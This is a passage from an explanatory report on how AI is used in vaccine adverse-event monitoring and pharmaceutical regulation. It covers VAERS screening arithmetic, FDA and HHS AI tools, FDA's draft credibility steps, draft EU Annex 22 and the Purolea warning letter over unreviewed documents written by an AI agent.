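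The AstraZeneca dispute shows the value of telling more than one organisation. The board sent its objection to two government agencies as well as the company, so AstraZeneca could not have kept the objection secret. A vaccine trial without public funding may have no such agencies in its oversight group. Its sponsor would have to appoint an outside contact and give that person the right to see the original evidence.

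If an alarm goes to two people, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. The sponsor can require one of them to respond within a fixed time, such as two working days for possible harm to volunteers, and send the alarm to the next person if neither responds. The sponsor also needs to store the alarm and the evidence where the people under suspicion can't delete them. Those people may include the AI system's administrator, who could also change its instructions or turn it off.

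## What does AI do to reports of harm after vaccination?

Once a vaccine is in general use, many early warnings come from patients and doctors outside the company. In the United States, their reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run together. Trained models can code the reports and search them for patterns. But a report shows only that someone fell ill after a vaccination, and software can't work out the cause from that alone.

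### From one report to a finding

Suppose a woman develops hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, ten days after receiving the example vaccine. Her doctor, the manufacturer and the woman herself each report it. The law requires health workers and manufacturers to report certain events, and patients may report anything, according to the National Academies' *Data Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025). The first task is to recognise that all three reports describe the same woman. Software can compare ages, vaccination dates, lot numbers and symptoms, though a mistyped date may hide a match.

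Staff or software then code the report by assigning standard medical terms to her symptoms. A code is not a diagnosis. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a recent VAERS study that counted any report coded with the term "hepatitis", whether or not a doctor had confirmed the illness.

Statistical screening then compares how often each term appears with each vaccine. If hepatitis appears unusually often with one vaccine, medical staff consider how serious the cases are, whether the vaccine could plausibly cause them, and whether they resemble a known illness. For COVID-19 vaccines, staff also requested medical records for every serious report.

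If reviewers still suspect the vaccine after the review, researchers test the suspicion in a controlled study. CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records from 11 care organisations covering about 15 million people a year, and each week compares illness rates after vaccination with those in a comparison group, according to KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?* (2025). FDA has access to larger sets of records, but data in one of its systems arrive three months late on average.

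This route has led to the withdrawal of a vaccine. In July 1999, the CDC published 15 VAERS reports of infants who developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. It recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, as the physician Jake Scott recounts in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota.

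### Why reports alone can't show causation

VAERS usually can't provide a rate because it doesn't record how many people were vaccinated. Thirty reports of hepatitis could mean 30 cases per million people if one million received the vaccine, or three per million if ten million did.

Even a count of doses doesn't settle the question. Suppose five million people have received the example vaccine, and one person in 100,000 develops hepatitis in a given month for other reasons. About 50 of them would coincidentally fall ill in the month after the injection, so 30 reports might look reassuring. But if people report only a third of cases, 30 reports represent 90 cases, far more than the expected 50. Analysts can't tell from the reports alone what share of cases they represent, and that share can change when a possible side effect is in the news.

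For COVID-19 vaccines, the government tracked each dose, along with the recipient's age and sex, so CDC could compare the number of reports per dose with the usual rate of each illness. The National Academies point out that, because reporting is incomplete, the reported rate should normally be below the usual rate, so a reported rate close to the usual rate is already a reason to investigate.

In a few situations, the reports nearly prove that a vaccine caused the harm. For example, a severe allergic reaction that begins minutes after an injection has few other likely explanations. For most illnesses, researchers need to compare vaccinated people with similar people who were not vaccinated.

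### How coding errors change the reporting ratio

Without a count of doses, investigators can still compare reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = share of this vaccine's reports that include the event ÷ share of other vaccines' reports that include it.

Suppose hepatitis appears in 30 of 1,000 reports for the example vaccine and in 100 of 10,000 reports for other vaccines. The ratio is 3% ÷ 1%, or 3.0. Investigators typically call a result a potential signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers differ from what chance would produce. Here it is about 31, so hepatitis meets all three criteria.

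Now suppose an AI system codes the reports and wrongly adds hepatitis to 1% of those that don't describe it. That adds about 9.7 reports for the example vaccine and 99 for the others:

PRR = (39.7 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (199 ÷ 10,000) = 1.99.

The ratio is now just below 2, so a screen that requires all three criteria won't flag the signal, even though chi-squared is still about 17 and the difference is clearly not due to chance. A real database contains only whole reports, so a single report would determine whether the screen flags the signal. Nine false reports for the example vaccine would give a ratio of 1.96, and ten would give 2.01.

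As with an efficacy estimate, false codes distort the ratio more than codes missed equally often in both groups. The table also shows how a signal can appear when there is no real difference.

| What happens to the reports | Example vaccine | Other vaccines | Ratio | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference, correct coding | 30 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Real difference, one hepatitis report in ten missed in both groups | 27 of 1,000 | 90 of 10,000 | 3.0 | Yes |
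| Real difference, hepatitis wrongly added to 1% of the rest in both groups | 39.7 of 1,000 | 199 of 10,000 | 1.99 | No |
| No difference, correct coding | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 1.0 | No |
| No difference, each hepatitis case after the example vaccine counted three times | 30 of 1,020 | 100 of 10,000 | 2.9 | Yes |
| No difference, hepatitis wrongly added to 2% of the rest for the example vaccine only | 29.8 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 3.0 | Yes |

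The duplicates in the fifth row could easily occur with a new vaccine, when patients, doctors and the manufacturer are alert to side effects. Removing too many reports as duplicates causes the opposite error. If software wrongly removed 12 of the 30 real cases because the people were similar in age and vaccinated at the same clinic, the ratio would fall from 3.0 to 1.8.

The biased coding in the last row could come from a model's training. If the training reports often mentioned the new vaccine and hepatitis together, the model might be more likely to code "tired, off her food" as hepatitis when the report names that vaccine. As in a trial, a team could hide the vaccine's name from the model and compare its error rates between vaccines.

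### The signals that FDA's screen missed

The biggest recent dispute about screening concerns an ordinary statistical method used by FDA, empirical Bayesian data mining. It is related to the reporting ratio but pulls extreme results towards the average, so a handful of reports is less likely to raise an alarm. Tribe (2026) reports in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* that The BMJ published an investigation in September 2026 claiming that US officials knew this method might be missing some harmful effects of COVID-19 vaccines.

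The alleged fault is called masking. More than 90% of the roughly 1.1 million VAERS reports in the first year of vaccination concerned the two mRNA vaccines, from Pfizer and Moderna, according to *Advierten que el sistema que debía alertar sobre un efecto adverso clave* (2026), an account of the investigation by the Argentine news site Central de Noticias Madariaga. When the software compared one of these vaccines with all others, it was therefore largely comparing the two mRNA vaccines with each other.

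Suppose two new vaccines have 450,000 reports each, and 3% of each vaccine's reports include a particular event. Older vaccines together have 100,000 reports, and 1% include it. The comparison group for the first new vaccine then contains 14,500 reports of the event among 550,000, or 2.6%. The first vaccine's rate is only 1.1 times that, so the event doesn't stand out. If the analyst leaves the second new vaccine out of the comparison, the first vaccine's rate is 3.0 times the comparison group's.

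Central de Noticias Madariaga reports that FDA's algorithm raised no alert for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the mRNA vaccines can cause. The algorithm still hadn't flagged it in June 2021, when a CDC official presented figures showing 29 to 347 times as many reports of myocarditis and a related condition as expected among males aged 12 to 24. So the algorithm missed a real harm that officials could see by comparing reports with the usual rate of the illness. The National Academies say most safety assessments of COVID-19 vaccines relied on reports per dose, and that CDC and FDA interpreted both screening methods with caution.

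Critics also say officials rejected a better method. Ana Szarfman, an FDA scientist, worked with William DuMouchel, then chief statistician at Oracle, on an analysis that corrected for masking and produced dozens of statistically significant signals. *Senate Report* (Lucas, 2026) describes an interim report from a subcommittee chaired by the Republican senator Ron Johnson, which alleges that officials ignored her findings. According to *Wiseman Testimony*, a critic's statement to the Senate, officials had considered it "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" under an emergency authorisation. Wiseman objects that the correction was available in software FDA already used and that its developers published it in a leading journal in 2022. Publication in 2022 doesn't establish that the method was ready in early 2021, when the decision mattered most.

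Extra signals are useful only if enough of them are real. In *When statistical models fail*, the statistician Kaiser Fung (2026) argues that both methods in The BMJ's article failed, because the Bayesian one produced no signals and the reporting ratio produced alerts everywhere. The masking problem follows from simple arithmetic, whatever use campaigners make of it, although Gorski (2026), in *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative*, rejects the investigation as a repetition of an old anti-vaccine claim. An AI system that searched the same reports with the same comparison group would also have this problem.

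Another complaint is poor follow-up of reports. In 2023, The BMJ spoke to more than a dozen people who had filed serious reports, and found that clinical reviewers had contacted them months later or not at all. According to Medical Xpress (2023), FDA replied that its own and CDC's physicians and epidemiologists continuously screened the reports for signals. That reply doesn't address the poor follow-up. AI could reduce the time staff spend coding reports, but it can't extract a blood test result that nobody requested from the hospital.

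### How well do language models read the reports?

In 2024, Yiming Li and colleagues tested how well language models could pick out adverse events from the written descriptions in VAERS reports about influenza vaccines. The best was a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on such reports. It had an F1 score of 0.70 when its wording had to match the human annotation exactly, and 0.82 when a partial match was enough. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true events that a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

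Some of the mismatches would do no harm, since "fever" and "high fever" might receive the same code. The newer models that have replaced GPT-3.5 would probably do better. But even a much higher F1 score wouldn't show whether a model is safe to use for screening, because one false code per 100 reports can be enough to lose a signal. A developer would need to report false codes separately for each event and vaccine.

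In 2020 the UK's regulator, the MHRA, decided that it couldn't wait for that kind of evidence. It awarded Genpact, an outsourcing company, a £1.5 million contract for AI software to process the large number of reports it expected about COVID-19 vaccines. It justified skipping the usual competition by saying that its older systems couldn't handle the volume, and that without the tool it would be slower to identify safety problems. The contract shows what the MHRA expected to need, not whether the software coded reports accurately or found a safety problem.

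### The health department's hypothesis tool

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes FDA and CDC, has been developing a language-model tool for VAERS since December 2023. The tool is meant to produce customised searches of the database for reviewers, according to *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an early entry in HHS's list of AI projects. HHS rated the tool as affecting neither people's rights nor their safety, and said only limited documentation was available for review within the agency.

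That rating seems generous even for a search tool. A reviewer might ask for every case of liver damage and get only the reports coded "hepatitis", not those coded "liver injury". Unless she checked the search terms, she could conclude there was no pattern.

The department's inventory for 2025 describes a more ambitious tool that would find patterns in VAERS and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines. HHS had not deployed the tool when it released the inventory in early 2026, according to *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a Wired report carried by Mother Jones. CIDRAP's summary of the vaccine measures that HHS announced in October doesn't mention the tool.

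Jesse Goodman, a physician at Georgetown University, told Wired that language models might detect unknown safety problems. He also expected "a lot of false alerts" that skilled people would have to investigate, and noted that the CDC had lost many staff. Suppose the tool proposes 500 links, of which five are real, and reviewing the records behind each link takes two working days. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 working days, or more than four people working for a year. With only one reviewer, a real harm could go unreviewed for years.

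Other experts feared that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., could use the tool's output to support his campaign against vaccines. Kennedy founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, and in his first year he dismissed all 17 members of CDC's vaccine advisory committee, according to *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Leslie Lenert, a former CDC informatics director, told Wired that some people at FDA were already treating VAERS as more than exploratory. In a staff memo that cited no evidence, Vinay Prasad, then head of FDA's vaccine centre, had blamed COVID-19 vaccines for the deaths of at least ten children, which FDA staff had previously reviewed.

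A hypothesis tool would make it easier to report evidence selectively. An official could publish the three most alarming of its 500 suggestions and never mention the rest. Controlled studies are supposed to correct this, but officials can also withhold those. According to another opinion article, CIDRAP's *Why the FDA tried to bury studies showing vaccines are safe*, FDA scientists were directed in October 2025 to withdraw two COVID-19 vaccine safety studies that journals had accepted. An HHS spokesman said the studies' evidence didn't support their broad conclusions.

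### What AEMS changed

In March 2026, FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which displays reports about drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food in one place. Marty Makary, then FDA's commissioner, said the old databases were fragmented and created blind spots. Each year, FDA had been spending about $37 million to handle about six million reports in seven databases. It expected to save about $120 million over five years and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly.

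VAERS still exists, although FDA's announcement listed it among the systems that AEMS replaces. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) explains that people report to VAERS as before and that AEMS displays the data. The vaccine pages refresh daily. Before viewing them, users must acknowledge one notice that the reports don't prove causation and another that they can't be used to compare rates between products.

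Fiscus, a physician at an association of immunisation managers, expects more claims of vaccine injury despite the notices, because more people will see the data and AEMS leaves out much of the detail about each case. Fast publication can also mean that users see reports before staff have matched duplicates or obtained medical records, but it can help outsiders notice a pattern sooner. The BMJ complained in 2023 that the public saw only the initial reports. Fiscus says CDC's separate search tool now includes follow-up reports too.

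It isn't clear what AI does in AEMS. FDA's announcement quotes its chief AI officer but mentions no AI function. *FDA Launches New AI-Powered System to Track Drug and Vaccine Side Effects*, in the health-marketing newsletter takecontrol, says AI handles data entry and coding, but that is weak evidence. *FDA Unveils New Vaccine Injury Tracking System*, in the campaign newsletter tdefender, says Fox News reported that AI would support the platform. A researcher at Children's Health Defense, the group Kennedy founded, told tdefender that AI decisions are hard to trace and that nobody is accountable for them. If AI does code the reports, FDA could answer part of that objection by publishing the model's version and error rates.

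On 8 October 2026, HHS (2026) announced further changes to VAERS. Among other measures, it plans to make the system easier to use and proposes to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. Electronic health records would also have to capture such events. CDC has awarded a contract worth nearly $1 million to update VAERS, according to UA.News' *US announces program to study claimed vaccine injuries*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica.

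Kennedy calls the present system "very bad" and says it can't show how rare vaccine injuries are. Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, replies that US monitoring detected myocarditis in about one in 20,000 young men after mRNA vaccines, and blood clots in about one in 500,000 people after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine (KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*). CIDRAP's Scott supports easier reporting but warns that paying for reports will increase recorded injuries whether or not real ones rise. The reporting ratio would stay the same if payment doubled every kind of report for every vaccine, but if payment mainly encouraged doctors to report injuries already widely suspected of particular vaccines, the ratios for those injuries would rise even if the injuries themselves did not.

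### AI analyses by outside parties

Anyone can now download the public data, run a language model on them and publish the result without getting the method approved first. The two examples here are not evidence about the vaccines.

The first uses V-safe, a CDC programme in which about ten million vaccinated people answered questions about their health by phone. *The fatal flaw in the APPC white paper* (vaccinedatascience) describes how a campaigner gave each person's answers to a language model, which filled in a fixed set of fields, and then added up the results to count cancers, deaths and a proposed post-vaccination syndrome. He built a viewer so that people could check some of the model's decisions against the original answers, which is good practice. He concedes in *Big Tech and the broader AI ecosystem have become a laughing stock* (vaccinedatascience) that his findings are not "validated,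 production-grade" work.

Even if the extraction were perfect, V-safe has no unvaccinated comparison group. Among ten million people, doctors would diagnose tens of thousands of cancers in an ordinary year, so a list of cancers after vaccination doesn't suggest that vaccination caused them. The published totals also need checking, because the campaigner reports 214 "atypical" cancers but then appears to count 314 in one subgroup of them. An outside reviewer would probably have asked him to explain this before publication. His complaint that few people have studied the millions of free-text answers is more reasonable. A language model could help analyze those answers if researchers measured its errors and added a comparison group.

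The second example comes from *Lost Signals*, an account of a VAERS analysis by the campaign group imahealth. The author combined eight codes for pregnancy loss and reported that the signal rose by 146%. Combining codes can be sensible, since one illness may be recorded under several codes. But it always increases the number of reports counted, so the analyst has to choose the codes before seeing the results and combine the same ones for the comparison vaccines.

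The author also gave data on myocarditis to an AI tool called Manus, which scored the link with the vaccine at 9.76 out of 10. The link was well known, so the tool could have produced a high score from its training without using the data. A better test would hide the names of the vaccine and the events, and include events that controlled studies have shown the vaccine does not cause. If the tool gave those events high scores too, its score for myocarditis would not be evidence of a link.

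## What do the rules require before an AI-assisted result counts?

Anyone can publish an AI analysis of publicly available safety reports without permission, but by law certain people must approve a vaccine manufacturer's results, and they remain responsible for a model's errors. Regulators haven't yet settled how much those people must know about a model before they approve results.

### Which rules are binding?

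The binding rules are general. In the United States, the manufacturing regulations that require the quality unit's approval also require manufacturers to check a computer's inputs and outputs for accuracy. How much they must check depends on how complex and reliable the system is. A drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if nobody finds a fault in it.

EU law likewise requires manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and the EudraLex Volume 4 guidelines explain how. Neither the US nor the EU manufacturing rules deal specifically with AI, but the law firm Arnold & Porter's notice *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) states that "regulatory silence is not a prohibition".

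The texts that do deal with AI are guidance or drafts. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft that covers drugs and biological products, including vaccines. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, even after the guidance is final. *Annex 22* is a draft on AI in manufacturing from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates in the EU and many other countries. Once final, it would become part of EudraLex Volume 4, whose guidelines inspectors use to judge factories, so a company that ignored it would have to justify its approach.

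| Text | What it covers | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing regulations | Quality unit, records, validation, computers | Binding | In force |
| EU manufacturing legislation | The duty to follow GMP | Binding | In force |
| Annex 11 | Computers in manufacturing | Guideline for applying EU law | In use since 2011; revision under way |
| Annex 22 | AI in manufacturing | None yet; would be a guideline like Annex 11 | Draft; publication expected in early 2027 |
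| FDA's AI guidance | AI evidence on safety, effectiveness and quality | Recommendations only | Issued as a draft in January 2025; still a draft in August 2026 |
| EMA–FDA principles | AI in drug development | Recommendations only | Published in January 2026 |
| ICH E6(R3) | How to run clinical trials | International guideline | Final |
| CIOMS report | AI in monitoring side effects | Expert advice | Published |

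### The seven steps of FDA's draft guidance

FDA's draft sets out seven steps for showing that a model is credible for its context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering a stated question. A plaque counter might be credible for comparing formulations in early research but not for releasing lots.

Suppose a laboratory wants to use plaque-counting software on the example vaccine. Under one plan, the software's count is the only evidence of a lot's potency, though the quality unit must still approve the lot because US law doesn't let a model do so. Under another, an analyst also counts the same plates without seeing the software's figure, and the lot passes only if both counts reach the minimum.

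| Step | Counter alone | Counter beside a manual count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Does this lot have at least 30 million infectious units per millilitre? | The same |
| 2. Define the context of use | The software's count decides whether potency passes | The software and an analyst count separately, and both results must pass |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High influence and high consequence: high risk | Low influence and high consequence: medium risk |
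| 4. Plan how to establish credibility | Full details of the model and its data, with strict limits on bias near 30 million | Possibly less detail, plus a test of the software and analyst together |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Count new plates under routine conditions | The same, with the analyst working as in routine use |
| 6. Report the results and any departures from the plan | Explain, for example, why some crowded plates were left out | Also report how often the two counts disagreed |
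| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate | If it isn't, add a manual count or improve the model | If it isn't, improve the model or rely on the manual count |

Model risk, in step 3, combines influence and consequence. Influence is how much the model's evidence counts compared with the other evidence, and consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. A weak lot could leave thousands of people poorly protected no matter how the company uses the model to count plaques, so the consequence is high in both columns and only the influence differs.

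FDA hasn't rated a plaque counter. The ratings in the table follow FDA's hypothetical example of software that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence of an error is high, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so FDA rates the software's influence as low and the risk as medium. In FDA's other example, the risk is high because both influence and consequence are high: a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction.

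A second measurement doesn't always make a model's influence low. Testing a small sample of vials is a good way to catch a fault that affects the whole batch, but it can easily miss one that affects only a few vials.

The plaque counter's influence depends on how the laboratory uses the software's count and the manual count. If the software counts about 26% too many plaques, the weak lot described earlier, whose true potency is 11% below the minimum, has a 69% chance of passing on the software's count alone. Averaging that count with an unbiased manual count of the same plates only lowers the chance to 50%. Requiring both counts to pass lowers it to 31%, the same as with the manual count alone. A company that described its plan only as "AI with a manual check" would leave out the most important detail, which is how it uses the two counts.

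Step 4 involves most of the work. The company describes the model's inputs, outputs and design, the data used to build it, and how people labelled those data. For a plaque counter, the description includes who marked the plaques in the training images. The company then tests the finished model on separate data and gives a confidence interval for every performance figure. FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models, and for all of it and more for high-risk ones. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together, which is sensible because people often miss a model's mistakes.

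FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with the agency before carrying it out. They may have to submit the final report or just keep it for inspectors. If the evidence falls short, a company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, train it on more data, add controls or change the modelling approach. It can also revise or abandon the proposed use. For example, adding a manual count to the first plaque counter would make it the same as the second.

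The manufacturer should also keep checking the model after it goes into use. If the laboratory replaces its camera, staff should assess the change through the company's quality system and may need to retest the counter. If the change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer has to report it under the existing rules on changes to licensed products. FDA's draft allows for models that keep adapting in use if the manufacturer monitors and evaluates the changes.

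### What draft Annex 22 would require

Draft Annex 22 is stricter about which models a manufacturer may use. It covers critical uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, PIC/S would accept only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). A plaque-counting model that is frozen before use would normally qualify, but one that kept learning from new plates would not, even if an analyst checked its counts.

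Before testing begins, someone who knows the process well must be responsible for describing the model's task and the data it will receive, including rare variations. An incomplete description can have serious results. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a tool that rated the risk of manufacturing deviations, which are departures from approved procedures. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the unnamed company also used it at a packaging site. Without familiar words such as "sterile", it rated deviations as low or medium risk, including some that were high risk. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable. They found the problem only when they compared several months of results by site.

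The same expert sets the acceptance criteria, which should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. A company therefore has to know how well its staff perform now, and most have never measured it, according to Drapeau (2026) in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If inspectors miss two of 100 defective vials, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, which is too wide to show whether a model that misses 4% is better or worse.

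The test data should cover every relevant subgroup, such as each site or type of equipment, with enough examples in each for reliable figures. Suppose the difference between a plaque counter's titres and manual titres varies from well to well by about 0.19 log units, as in the earlier comparison. The laboratory would need about 56 wells to estimate the average difference to within 0.05 log units. To do this for each camera at two sites with three cameras each, it would need about 336 wells.

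The company should also keep the test data away from the people who build the model. Under the draft, it would restrict access, log every use and keep no copies elsewhere. A plate photographed for training generally couldn't serve again in the final test, even with a new photograph. (The draft uses "validation data" for the data developers use while adjusting a model. FDA calls these "tuning data", partly because in a laboratory "validation" means showing that a finished method works.)

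During testing, the system should also record which features of the input led to each decision, and someone should review them. For a plaque counter, the record could be a heat map showing which parts of the photograph affected the count. If the map highlighted the handwritten dilution on the plate's lid, the model might have learned to guess the count from the dilution.

The system should also log a confidence score where applicable, and the company should consider having it mark very uncertain results as "undecided" instead of giving an answer. This helps only if the model gives its wrong results lower scores. If a counter would misread 30 wells in 1,000 and marks 20 of them as undecided, an analyst can read those 20, but the other 10 still look like ordinary results.

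Under the draft, a company can test a model less if a person makes the final decision with the model's help. The company should then keep records of the person's reviews and monitor their training and consistency, as it would for any manual task. For critical work, this may mean reviewing or testing every output. But in Bhandari's example, reviewing every rating didn't reveal the pattern. The draft partly addresses this weakness by also calling for regular checks of the model's performance and of whether its inputs have changed.

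### Should language models be allowed in critical work?

Draft Annex 22 would keep generative AI, including language models, out of critical manufacturing work. Companies could still use it for non-critical work if qualified staff made sure its output was suitable. The draft's stated concern is that a language model may give different outputs for the same input.

Variable output is a weak reason by itself to exclude language models. A deterministic plaque counter can make the same mistake on every plate, and manufacturers already control variable processes such as assays on living cells. A company can also remove most of the variation from a fixed language model's output, but the draft would still exclude the model by name.

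The stronger reasons concern evidence and control. Drapeau, who has worked in sterile manufacturing, points out four problems with applying the draft's own requirements to a language model:

- The manufacturer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't show that its test cases weren't among them.
- When asked to explain a decision, the model produces more text, which may not describe how it reached the decision.
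- The model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false, so a confidence threshold may not stop it.
- The supplier can change the model, and the manufacturer may not know.

Drapeau nevertheless thinks that manufacturers could control the risk by treating the person and the model as one unit. He argues that GMP requires manufacturers to train people and check their work, but doesn't require people to be deterministic. He would have manufacturers qualify each person to use a specific version of a model for a specific task, and require a new assessment if the person, version or task changed. The qualification would test whether the person could catch known types of error, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. He concedes that reviewers may still miss errors in a finished document.

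Industry groups also want a more flexible rule. At a meeting in February 2026, they asked regulators to consider allowing language models in critical work under a robust, risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). The consultation on Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that many stakeholders said the guidance should consider how critical a task is and what controls the company has, rather than ban particular technologies outright.

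The draft already allows language models for tasks such as drafting a training schedule, which clearly needs less control than deciding whether a lot is safe, so the dispute is only about critical work. Excluding language models from it matters little for reading assays, because fixed image models can do that. It matters more for tasks such as reviewing batch records or sorting deviation reports, where language models can handle wording that a simpler classifier would miss. For those tasks, regulators need evidence that the safeguards work, and they don't yet seem to have it.

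EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to look for that evidence. According to its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails could stop invented data or wrong recommendations, whether they would keep working after a model changed, and whether some decisions were too critical for any combination of guardrails and human oversight. It also asked what happens when the safeguards are outside the manufacturer's control, for example on a supplier's cloud service.

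The first day of EMA's expert workshop on Annex 22 was public, and on the second the drafting group reviewed the experts' contributions in private. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) names only presenters from industry associations or professional societies for the six topics. These groups know how factories work, but their members stand to gain from a looser rule.

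Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, discussed the annex before the workshop in an interview in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said the drafters would decide whether to shift the annex's focus from whether a model is deterministic to how it affects product quality and patient safety, and how the company reduces the risk.

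EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European regulators, gives early 2027 as the date. The exclusion was still in the published draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online. Until a final version takes effect, inspectors have to apply Annex 11, which the authorities last substantially updated in 2011. The authorities are also revising Annex 11, and the consultation on that revision drew about 2,900 comments.

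### The Purolea warning letter

In an April 2026 warning letter, FDA told a small manufacturer that it had broken the law by failing to review documents an AI had written (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The company made homeopathic products, not vaccines, and FDA applied manufacturing rules that were decades old.

FDA inspected the factory in October 2025. Purolea told the investigators that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. FDA said Purolea should have reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with the rules. Purolea did not, which broke the regulation that makes the quality unit responsible for approving specifications and procedures.

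Purolea had also sold its products without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. FDA treated this as overreliance on AI.

The use of AI was only one of the problems at Purolea. The investigators also found insects, filth and leaves in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. FDA considered two of its products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, unapproved drugs. A competent company that used AI to draft the same documents and reviewed them properly would be in a very different position.

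Even so, vaccine makers have reason to take the letter seriously. FDA's drug centre sent it, and a different FDA centre regulates vaccines, but the same quality-unit rule applies to both kinds of product. FDA's seven recommended steps are guidance, so it can't punish a company simply for skipping one. But it can enforce binding law, and it warned Purolea, which had already stopped production, that failing to correct its violations promptly could lead to seizure of its products or a court order.

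A reviewer might not have noticed the missing process validation by reading the AI's documents, because omissions are hard to spot in a finished document. The reviewer would have had to compare the documents with the regulations.

FDA said that if Purolea resumed production, someone authorized by its quality unit would have to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Michael Davis, acting director of the drug centre, later said an expert must do this before the company acts on the output. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) raises the question of how much review this requires. A company might reasonably check a reliable tool less often, but quality staff have little incentive to do so if FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they miss.

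The general rule on computers lets the amount of checking depend on a system's complexity and reliability, but it doesn't specify how reliable a model must be before staff can check a sample of its output instead of all of it. A warning letter doesn't settle that question either, because it went to a company that apparently reviewed nothing.

### What applies to trials and reports of harm?

In January 2026, EMA and FDA published ten shared principles for AI across drug development. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* calls for a clear context of use, good documentation of data, testing in proportion to risk, and maintenance throughout a model's life, among other things. The principles are for companies to consider, so a vaccine developer can use them to prepare questions for regulators but can't prove compliance by checking off all ten. The two agencies are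 also working on a shared glossary of about 50 terms, which could reduce confusion for companies over, for example, the two meanings of "validation".

The main guideline for clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), which covers computer systems in general. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and the industry agree on common standards. A sponsor can hire others to run a system or analyse data, but it remains responsible for its part of the trial and for the reliability of the results. The sponsor should validate each system according to what it is for and how important its data are, and should protect the blinding when deciding who can see what. A model that decides which fevers count as cases would therefore need much more testing than one that schedules clinic visits. The guideline also supports keeping the treatment codes away from any agent that works for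 the blinded team.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has published a report of expert advice on AI in pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of side effects. It recommends matching testing and human oversight to the risk of each use. EMA calls the report an important foundation for future guidance. Companies generally don't submit their pharmacovigilance procedures to FDA, but they must keep them ready for inspectors, and FDA's draft would let them do the same with evidence about a model. FDA might therefore not learn until an inspection that a model used to code reports of harm was wrongly adding hepatitis to one in 100 of them.

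EMA plans a public consultation on AI in pharmacovigilance in the second quarter of 2027. In a survey about what the consultation should cover, the regulators and companies that responded early ranked human oversight as the most critical topic. EMA also plans a workshop on AI in clinical development in early 2027 and expected a mature draft on computer systems in trials by late 2026.

### What no text yet settles

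None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy for a model that counts cases in a vaccine trial. A sponsor could follow all seven of FDA's steps and report a specificity of 99%, with a confidence interval. In the example trial, that model would lower the efficacy estimate from 80% to 51%, but FDA's draft sets no accuracy threshold that would rule the model out. The sponsor or an FDA reviewer would have to work out the effect on the trial. Annex 22 covers manufacturing, and its rule that a model must match the process it replaces sets no absolute threshold.

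Another gap is that draft Annex 22 never uses the word "agent". An agent that runs on a language model would fall under the exclusion, but some agents combine a language model with ordinary software and fixed classifiers. For example, an agent might read batch records, run an approved plaque counter and fill in the lot release protocol. The plaque counter could be acceptable by itself, but the language model might copy the count into the wrong row.

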